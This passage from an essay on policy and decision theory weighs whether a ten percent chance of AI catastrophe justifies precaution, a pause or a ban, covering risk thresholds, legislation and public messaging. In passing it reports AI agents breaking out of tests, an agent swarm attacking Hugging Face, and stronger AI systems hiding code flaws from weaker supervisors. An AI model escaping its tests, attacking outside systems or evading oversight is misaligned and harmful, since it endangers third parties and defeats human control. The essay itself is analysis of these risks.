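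The weak form isn't enough to support the ten percent argument, because it removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't establish that a risk is too high. The argument doesn't need the strong form, because it starts from a substantial probability rather than a mere possibility. A speaker who falls back on "nobody can prove that AI is safe" has switched to the strong form and has to answer Sunstein's main objection.

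### Why the strong form forbids every option

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle leads "in no direction at all". Every precaution carries risks, as does doing nothing, so a rule against all risky steps forbids everything. Long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the American government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close local water companies, whose customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic.

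A pause in AI development has similar problems. If only the careful developers stop, the others take the lead. Anthropic has said this about itself, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. Downes (2026) repeats the line in a commentary on Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's report made any pause conditional on well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping together, with a way to verify that they had.

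Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if AI development continues. A pause that holds would cut the risk to 4 percent, but a pause that collapses and leaves a reckless developer in front would raise it to 16 percent. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if it is more likely than not to hold. These numbers are invented, but anyone who supports or opposes a pause is relying on some judgment about how likely it is to hold and how much the risk would change if it held or collapsed.

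The danger from rivals may also be smaller than it looks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. That is plausible while China is behind, but would not hold if Chinese companies no longer needed American models.

Delaying AI could also delay cures for disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. If AI could prevent even a tenth of the world's roughly 62 million deaths a year, each year of delay would mean about six million deaths that AI could have prevented. A pause might also leave people without AI's help against an engineered virus or a cyberattack. In *We Must Pace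 the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defenses against badly built ones.

Under the strong form, governments may neither allow AI development nor pause it. Most people who invoke precaution feel sure that it favors the pause, and Sunstein offers an explanation. People mind losses more than missing out on gains of the same size, tend to think of the existing situation as safe, and pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. His example is air travel, which worries the public far more than heat waves do. The airplane question makes AI risk vivid in the same way, but it doesn't bring to mind the patient who dies waiting for a cure.

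The warning about the image is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. People can also neglect a danger because they have never seen it happen.

Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong form as a rule that requires companies to research the dangers of their products and show that the products are safe. On this reading, an AI company would have to meet some standard of evidence before going ahead, but would not need to prove its system perfectly safe.

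That answers the charge of paralysis for most products. AI is a harder case, because the precautions could themselves end in catastrophe. The philosopher Martin Peterson once formulated a rule that excludes any option with a nonzero chance of an outcome worse than some fixed minimum. If extinction is below that minimum, the rule leaves no options. It excludes building superintelligence, pausing (because somebody else might build it), and enforcing a treaty (because that might start a nuclear war).

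Raising the threshold from zero to 1 percent would help, because the rule might then permit a treaty while still forbidding AI development at a ten percent risk. But Steel warns in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a threshold only postpones the problem. If the treaty itself carried a 2 percent risk, the rule would forbid both the treaty and AI development.

### The one percent doctrine

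In November 2001 intelligence officials told US Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney answered that if there was a 1 percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by a hundred without changing the harm done by the response. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a hostile government will give terrorists a bomb that would kill a million people, and that a war to prevent this would kill 100,000. The war would prevent 10,000 expected deaths and cause ten times as many. To someone who treats the bomb as certain, the same war appears to save a net 900,000 lives.

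Suskind argues that this thinking shaped the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The invading armies found none of the weapons stockpiles the American government had warned about, and the war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

The ten percent argument doesn't require Cheney's mistake of treating a small chance as a certainty. A person can find a ten percent chance of catastrophe far too high without exaggerating it. But the two cases are similar in other ways that should worry supporters of the argument. The public cannot check most of what AI companies know about their own systems, just as it could not check the intelligence reports. In both cases, fear of one danger can also distract people from the dangers of the response.

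This matters most when the response is violent. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He thinks disaster is close to certain otherwise, so someone who puts the chance at ten percent can't adopt his recommendation for the same reason. If a strike had a five percent chance of starting a nuclear war, Yudkowsky might think it worth the risk, but someone with the lower estimate would have good reason to refuse.

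### Limited principles for catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps precaution within bounds by restricting it to certain cases. In those cases he recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin is far too cautious. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that is worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with one that is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first even if the second has a 99 percent chance of being worth 15. Gardiner therefore sets four conditions:

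1. Nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, or at best only very insecurely.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to something unacceptable.
4. The outcomes in question are realistic.

AI seems to meet the condition about likelihoods, since qualified people's estimates run from well under 1 percent to 70 percent, but this complicates the ten percent argument. If ten percent is a reliable estimate, a person can weigh it in the ordinary way and doesn't need maximin. If it isn't reliable, she may use maximin but should stop presenting ten percent as a finding, though she can still cite the expert estimates to help show that the threat is realistic.

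Hopster notes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in this debate seem to agree that a threat must be realistic to justify precaution. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the AI scenarios "preposterous", beginning with one in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He may be right about that one, but a permanent loss of control would not have to involve anything so strange, and AI agents have already broken out of tests and attacked outside companies. AI probably meets the condition even for people who think ten percent is much too high.

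The condition about gains is harder to meet, because people with terminal illnesses, and anyone who shares Amodei's hopes for medicine, care a great deal about what AI might achieve. A delay of a year or two comes closer to meeting this condition than a permanent ban does, because most people could still enjoy the gains later.

Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but maximin favors caution only if the cautious option has a better worst case. When one company pauses alone, the worst case is still extinction, caused by another developer's AI, so maximin gives no reason to prefer pausing. A pause that bound every capable developer could have a better worst case. Gardiner's conditions therefore give fairly good support to a temporary international pause that governments can enforce, but hardly any to a company stopping on its own.

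Steel objects that conditions this strict leave only easy cases, where most other decision rules would give the same answer. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, using examples from navigation to argue that no single rule can capture precaution. Both criticisms matter more to a general theory of precaution than to someone deciding about AI, who can use the conditions as a checklist without treating them as a definition.

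In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also accepts special precautions against catastrophes, for three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a truly catastrophic event, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. The point about delay fits AI less well, since many people who warn about AI expect the danger within years.

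Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes that when regulators lack information about an irreversible harm, they pay for an "option" to prevent it later. With AI, the option could be the ability to stop. Governments could set up inspections, track advanced computer chips and negotiate with rivals before deciding whether they need a pause. Anthropic asked for something like this in June 2026, when it said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent could support paying for the option even if she opposed a pause today.

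Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) argues that maximin is generally a terrible idea for regulation but attractive in some circumstances. One is when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, as with a ten percent chance of extinction. Another is when nobody can assign probabilities, and his later article *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* mentions AI as a possible example. The legal publication Lawfare makes the stronger claim that AI is a prime example of a technology that justifies a maximin approach.

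Sunstein warns of a problem that weakens this case. Some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit, and a regulator who looks only at the worst outcome will give up that chance without noticing. AI could be such a technology. The limited principles still support strong precautions against AI, but regulators also need to ask what would be lost by taking each one.

Steel's version of the precautionary principle limits precautions by requiring them to be proportionate, which he defines as consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also forbid it. A rule against anything that might cause extinction fails this test, because it would forbid a treaty that might lead to nuclear war. The test also counts against defending a preventive war as a precaution, and Steel mentions the invasion of Iraq as an example. Efficiency means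 choosing the cheapest consistent precaution.

To apply this, Steel starts by choosing a safety target. Suppose a government wants the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade to be below 1 percent, and that testing would reduce it from 10 percent to 6 percent, an international slowdown to 0.8 percent and a total ban to 0.3 percent. Only the slowdown and the ban would meet the target, so the government should choose whichever costs less, provided that the risks of enforcing it are also below 1 percent. If the target were one in a million, none of the three policies would meet it.

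### What level of risk would be acceptable

Stating a risk target is also the most direct answer to the charge that precaution has no limit. Anyone who states one admits that they would tolerate some chance of catastrophe, which many versions of the precautionary principle have trouble allowing. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions are difficult to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

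The most famous limit comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project. Before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

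No known calculation gives that number. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted that they had ruled the reaction out and had never relied on such odds. In a 1946 report, three Los Alamos physicists found a runaway reaction very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have been describing the risk he would have tolerated rather than one anyone had calculated. In 2025 the Guardian gave the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower than the original.

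Even if the story is true, a limit of three in a million was not absurdly cautious. With about 2.4 billion people alive in 1945, it meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than died on an average day of the Second World War. Compton could have used that comparison to defend a higher limit, unless he thought human extinction was worse than the deaths of everyone then living.

Nuclear power regulators have set numerical limits on risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's existing risk of a prompt accidental death, an increase of about one in two million per year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. The United States has about 94 reactors, so if each were exactly at the benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country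 would be nearly 1 percent a year. A limit that sounds strict for one reactor can therefore allow a substantial risk across the industry, and the same would be true of a limit for each AI model.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a major industrial site is above one in 5,000 per year. For an accident that kills exactly 50, that limit equals 0.01 expected deaths per year. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from an event that kills all eight billion people would put the limit at one in 800 billion per year. Toby Ord estimated the combined extinction risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in a million per year, which is hundreds of thousands of times higher than this limit. The Executive did not design its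 rule for extinction risks, and no government could use a limit this strict.

Stuart Russell's proposed range for AI is less extreme but still well below Ord's estimate of natural risk. It would allow between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year worldwide. A limit that strict is hard to justify by counting only present lives if AI could save millions, but it makes more sense if the loss of every future generation also counts. Scott Aaronson's limit is much higher, at 2 percent in total. Charles Jones's acceptable risks vary even more widely because they depend on what people expect to gain.

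The table compares these limits. Ten percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, so the last column shows 1 percent divided by each yearly limit and 10 percent divided by each of the others.

| Limit | Value | Unit | Harm | How many times higher the ten percent risk is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health and Safety Executive, member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per person per year | Death | 100 |
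| Health and Safety Executive, large accident | 1 in 5,000 | Per site per year | 50 or more deaths | 50 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year | Damaged core, often with no deaths | 100 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nearby residents | About 1 in 2 million | Per person per year | Prompt death | 20,000 |
| US Food and Drug Administration, carcinogens in food | 1 in a million | Per person per lifetime | Cancer | 100,000 |
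| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million | One test | Everyone dies | About 33,000 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Per year | Human extinction | 1 million to 10 million |
| Aaronson | 2 percent | In total | Human extinction | 5 |

The food limit comes from a footnote in Sunstein's article. The comparisons are rough because the harms range from a damaged machine to the end of humanity, but ten percent exceeds every limit in the table. Only Aaronson's limit is close enough to ten percent that a moderate error in the estimate could change whether the risk exceeds it.

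Compton's limit covered a single test, so the total risk it allows depends on how many times the risk is taken. If AI companies released a hundred models a year and each carried a risk of three in a million, the yearly total would be about three in 10,000. That is at least 30,000 times Russell's limit, whereas Compton's figure for a single test is only a few hundred times higher than Russell's.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, uses the term "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of an extremely powerful AI. It is an estimate of the risk, not a limit on how much risk is acceptable. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones in simple games. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, which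 is used to rank chess players, supervision succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debate game and about 10 percent of the time when the stronger system was trying to hide a flaw in computer code. Tegmark himself estimates that a race to build human-level AI has a more than 90 percent chance of ending in a loss of control.

Games are weak evidence for a figure that high, since real developers could use other safeguards or decline to release a system they can't supervise. But Tegmark's demand that companies publish such a calculation is sensible, because without an estimate nobody can tell whether a company is within its limit.

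In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies state what probability of harm they consider acceptable and use it to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous without better safeguards. They say companies' day-to-day decisions should depend mainly on those capabilities, because tests can detect whether a model can help someone make a virus far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a pandemic. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable probability.

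AI companies have mostly adopted the part about capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and their policies usually describe what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is. But a company can revise its own rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep them.

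Developers must also be able to show that they have met a very low threshold. To show by trials alone that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an engineer needs about three million uses without a failure. When failure means extinction, not even one trial can be allowed to fail. The physicists at Los Alamos could use theory instead, because they understood how nuclei release energy and how quickly hot air loses it. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so adopting Russell's limit would amount to banning the most advanced systems until researchers develop one, which may be the right policy.

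The public has also expressed a view, though not as a probability. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 percent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. "Proven safe" could mean a risk of 1 percent to one person and one in a billion to another. A survey that asked people to choose between specific risks, and described the benefits, would be more useful to a government setting a threshold.

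### From "unacceptable" to a particular policy

Four people can agree that a ten percent risk is unacceptable and still want different policies. One thinks researchers lack good ideas for controlling AI, and wants to fund research. Another believes companies already know how to build safer systems but cut corners, and wants outside testers who can block a release. A third expects safety research to succeed given more time, and supports a coordinated slowdown. The fourth thinks that people will never control something much smarter than themselves and that a slowdown would only postpone the disaster, and calls for a ban.

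The airplane question doesn't address where the risk comes from or what would reduce it, and both are disputed. The economist Alan Randall, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reduces precaution to a formula: if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, use a remedy more potent than R. The ten percent argument offers something for E and T but doesn't specify R.

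Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. Surveys showing that researchers are worried are enough to justify research and disclosure. The case for binding rules rests more on what AI systems have done. But evidence about AI could arrive too late, so the size of the possible loss should also count when choosing a response.

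In his September essay, Amodei argues mainly for testing AI and slowing its development. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democracies then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators. Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting technical progress.

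Two developments persuaded Amodei more than any probability did. AI had begun to speed up its own improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

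How much a delay lowers the risk depends on the pace of safety research, as in Bostrom's timing model. A two-year delay would bring a 10 percent risk down to 2.5 percent if research halved it each year, but only to 8.1 percent if research cut it by a tenth each year. Even 2.5 percent is above Aaronson's limit, so someone who shared that limit would have to ask for a longer delay.

In November, Amodei followed up with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He also argued that careful choices can make the risk very small, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

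The ten percent argument is compatible with that point. Ten percent is an estimate of the risk on the present course, and people have more reason to act if they can change the odds. But Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can hold the company to that only if they know what level of risk would count as unsafe.

Support for slowing down goes beyond Anthropic. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until companies had established shared safety standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He says Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. Downes doubts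 whether the proposed measures address the danger the essay describes. Evaluators can report that a swarm of agents is out of control, but someone also needs the authority to shut it down.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In March he had drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The two proposals cite similar warnings, but the moratorium would also restrict harmless uses of AI and would not stop dangerous systems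 from running in existing data centers.

The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the danger in the ten percent argument. The other covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models arguably do so already, so the bill, read literally, could require the government to supervise their destruction. People would then lose many of AI's present benefits along with the danger. Someone who accepts the ten percent argument could support the narrower definition and reject the broader one.

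The bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Those penalties would not stop a foreign government, so the summary also calls for treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. If these failed, supporters of a worldwide ban would have to decide how much force to use against a country that kept building the banned systems. A person who puts the risk at ten percent should accept much less force than Yudkowsky would.

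## Ten percent as a public message, beside certainty and detailed estimates

The main attraction of ten percent as a public message is that campaigners can agree the present course is too dangerous even if they disagree about how much force a ban would justify. The message requires neither near certainty nor a precise estimate.

### The advantages of a modest claim

In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was turning to AI safety, partly because he was very worried about extinction. Gowers was less worried but agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute. Both could call a ten percent chance of catastrophe unacceptable without first settling how large the actual risk is.

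Reactions to a much stronger claim also suggest that a modest one is easier to accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, has an introduction to AI risk called *The Problem*. In it, MIRI writes that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. When MIRI posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader found that figure too aggressive for a short essay. Another would have been less critical if MIRI had argued only that AI seems extremely dangerous and human survival is uncertain.

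People can disagree sharply about how an AI catastrophe would unfold and still all put its probability far above ten percent. One commenter thought an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years with AI of nearly human ability before superintelligence arrived. That reduction would lower a 90 percent estimate to 30 percent.

If humanity is still here in 2036, someone who was 90 percent sure it would be extinct by then will look badly wrong, while someone who put the risk at 10 percent will have expected survival. But this also makes the 10 percent estimate hard to test. Survival is only 1.1 times as likely at a true risk of 1 percent as at 10 percent (0.99 ÷ 0.9), so ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the estimate had been too high.

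A percentage becomes easier to judge when people can compare it with a choice they understand. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a new kind of nuclear power that would give the world cheap, abundant energy but have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within the next 50 years. Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, thinks most people would hold off on using it. His example is fairer than the airplane question because people who refuse it give up something valuable.

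A modest claim also makes it clearer what critics reject. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the opening of *The basic argument for AI safety*, a philosopher complains that people who dismiss AI risk seldom explain whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it is not, two positions that need different defenses. One reader replied by disputing both the probability and the conclusion, which at least made the disagreement clear.

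Whether ten percent sounds moderate depends on the audience. Axios reports estimates as high as 99.99 percent, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Ten percent falls between these views. But in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) counts "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" among the most extreme views of AI risk. Most of the public had never heard the debate, and a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies does not sound moderate to them.

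Ten percent is therefore a middle position mainly among people who already discuss p(doom). Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes security experts whose view is closer to the middle of ordinary politics. They argue that the AI incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic, and people can agree with them without estimating the chance of extinction.

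### The controversy of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, added that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

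Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios. A week after the resignation, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reported 169 million.

Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as imposed by the AI industry itself. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, because he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI.

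His answer is fairly convincing about his own motives, but it doesn't cover Hubinger, who stayed. Still, announcing that the company has no plan for controlling its most dangerous future product seems unlikely to attract investors.

Other critics questioned the researchers' expertise. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had actually spent four months at Anthropic, and about three years in all at the two companies. Gold points out that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that neither man has ten years of professional experience. Inexperience is a weak objection to their claims about AI models, since nobody has decades of experience with systems this new. It is a stronger objection to their claims about dangers in other fields, such as biological weapons.

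The software engineer Bryan Cantrill developed that objection in an essay, *The contagion of fear* (2026), five days after the resignation. The essay begins with a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a lab full of students writing term papers and announced that a computer virus was spreading, so everyone had to eject their floppy disks. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters could not stop the panic.

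Willison (2026) quotes Cantrill's conclusion that experts hold the public's trust and must be especially careful when they raise an alarm. Cantrill complains that Coxon mentioned "hacking critical infrastructure" and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would happen, and that Coxon is not an expert on infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction.

The prank is a poor comparison in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Coxon and Hubinger appear to believe their warning. An expert who sincerely fears a disaster and says nothing also fails the public. But Cantrill is right to ask for an explanation. A speaker who gives only a percentage does not have to defend any particular scenario. That is an advantage in a slogan, but it is a fault in a warning because the audience has no scenario to check.

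Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Bernie Sanders invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. He had announced his bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, so the post did not prompt it.

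The ten percent figure alone can't explain all this attention. According to Lichtenberg, Geoffrey Hinton gave odds of 10 to 20 percent when he left Google in 2023. Jan Leike's similar post on resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. By September the public was much angrier with the industry. In two polls, at least 71 percent of respondents opposed building a data center near them.

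Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore no evidence for or against Hubinger's estimate, and only weak evidence that a percentage is a good way to warn people.

### What the researchers said and what people heard

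Coxon gave a deadline of the end of the decade but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the ten years to 2036. Hubinger began by agreeing with Coxon, which made the two claims easy to combine. The Irish Times column *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combines them in its title, then asks whether it is still worth investing in a pension. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean only about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030.

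The column's summary line puts the odds that humans will still exist in 2030 at "almost 90 per cent" and advises readers to make the most of it. The line is a joke, but some people will seriously interpret the figure that way. The remaining 90 percent is also not all safe. Hubinger's estimate covers only the death of all humans, so the rest includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, as well as disasters that kill billions.

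In the subheading of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Tom's Hardware calls the figure slightly lower than the New York Jets' chances of reaching the 2026 playoffs. A football fan would take ten percent to mean "probably not", but an airline passenger told of a ten percent chance of a crash would want to get off the plane, because the unlikely outcome is so much worse.

Other people heard the estimate as hostile. Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, turns Hubinger's fear into a threat by his employer. A threat is about something the speaker would do on purpose, and Hubinger was describing an outcome he wants to prevent. But the title expresses a reasonable complaint, since a company that builds something its own staff think may kill everyone is doing more than reporting a danger.

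According to Axios, people inside an AI lab can use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but the public increasingly heard a safety alarm. Axios's comparison with Boeing's head of safety conveyed how shocking the admission would be in any other industry, but it also made the estimate sound like the result of engineering tests. Hubinger meant to sound an alarm, so people who heard one understood him correctly, though anyone who thought the risk had been measured was mistaken.

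Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon's post left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

### The complaint that ten percent is too low

People who think disaster is likely have a different objection. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that recent warnings understate the danger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, and expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He uses 50 percent as a rough figure, to mean that several basic disagreements about AI are unresolved and will probably remain so until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause now.

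Much of this is compatible with the ten percent argument, which is also a case for acting before the experts agree. But how much people should do depends on the size of the estimate. A policy that halves the risk would reduce 10 percent to 5 percent, which a government might call a success, but it would reduce 90 percent only to 45 percent, and MIRI would be right to call that hopelessly inadequate.

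The ten percent message also raises a problem of honesty for people who believe the risk is much higher. When the LessWrong reader objected to MIRI's figure of over 90 percent, another reader replied that people who believe that figure would be dishonest to give a different one. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 90 percent chance of dying could truthfully say the chance is "more than 10 percent", but that would badly mislead the patient.

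Hinton's statements show how confusing a lower public number can be. MIRI quotes him saying that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him saying in April 2024, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". He may have changed his mind, or lowered his own estimate to allow for colleagues who disagree. A government that heard only one of these numbers could not tell which explanation was right.

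People with high estimates can use the ten percent argument honestly if they also state their own number. Irving could say that he thinks the risk is about 50 percent, but that a listener who thinks it is only 10 percent should still object. They then don't need to settle whose number is right.

Higher estimates can also discourage people from thinking about the risk. Gowers admits that he avoided thinking about extinction because he was worried about the moral responsibilities it might bring. He asked himself whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk, if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years. He eventually started reading about the subject. Others may not, though one mathematician's experience is little evidence of how common such avoidance is.

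### How people weigh a one-in-ten chance

Psychologists have found that people do not treat probabilities in proportion to their size. According to prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" rather than by its probability. For a simple chance of a loss with probability p, their 1992 version gives the weight as

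w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

With p = 0.1, the formula gives 0.204 ÷ (0.204 + 0.930)^1.449 = 0.204 ÷ 1.200 = 0.17. A person who fits the formula believes the chance is 10 percent but weights the loss by about 17 percent.

| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

A probability of 90 percent is nine times as large as one of 10 percent, but its weight is only about four and a half times as large. If people respond to AI risk in this way, a campaigner who says 10 percent rather than 90 percent loses less force than MIRI might fear.

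The table also suggests that people will undervalue partial solutions. Cutting a risk from 10 percent to 5 percent lowers the weight by 6 points, while cutting it from 5 percent to zero lowers it by 11, although both cuts prevent the same expected harm. This makes a ban presented as removing the danger more attractive than a slowdown that halves it, even before people consider whether the ban would work.

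Kahneman and Tversky estimated the exponent of 0.69 from students' choices between money gambles with stated odds. Human extinction is a very different kind of loss, and Hubinger's odds are disputed, so 17 percent is at best a rough guide to how the public would weigh his estimate.

The affect heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by the feelings it arouses, works in the other direction by making a risk that is hard to picture seem smaller than it is. Wiggins thinks this explains why warnings about AI have provoked so little reaction. The word "nuclear" brings to mind bombs and meltdowns, but most people know AI as something that makes everyday life a little easier. He expects "bland probabilities" to have little effect until AI causes something people feel directly, such as a long power cut or a serious data breach.

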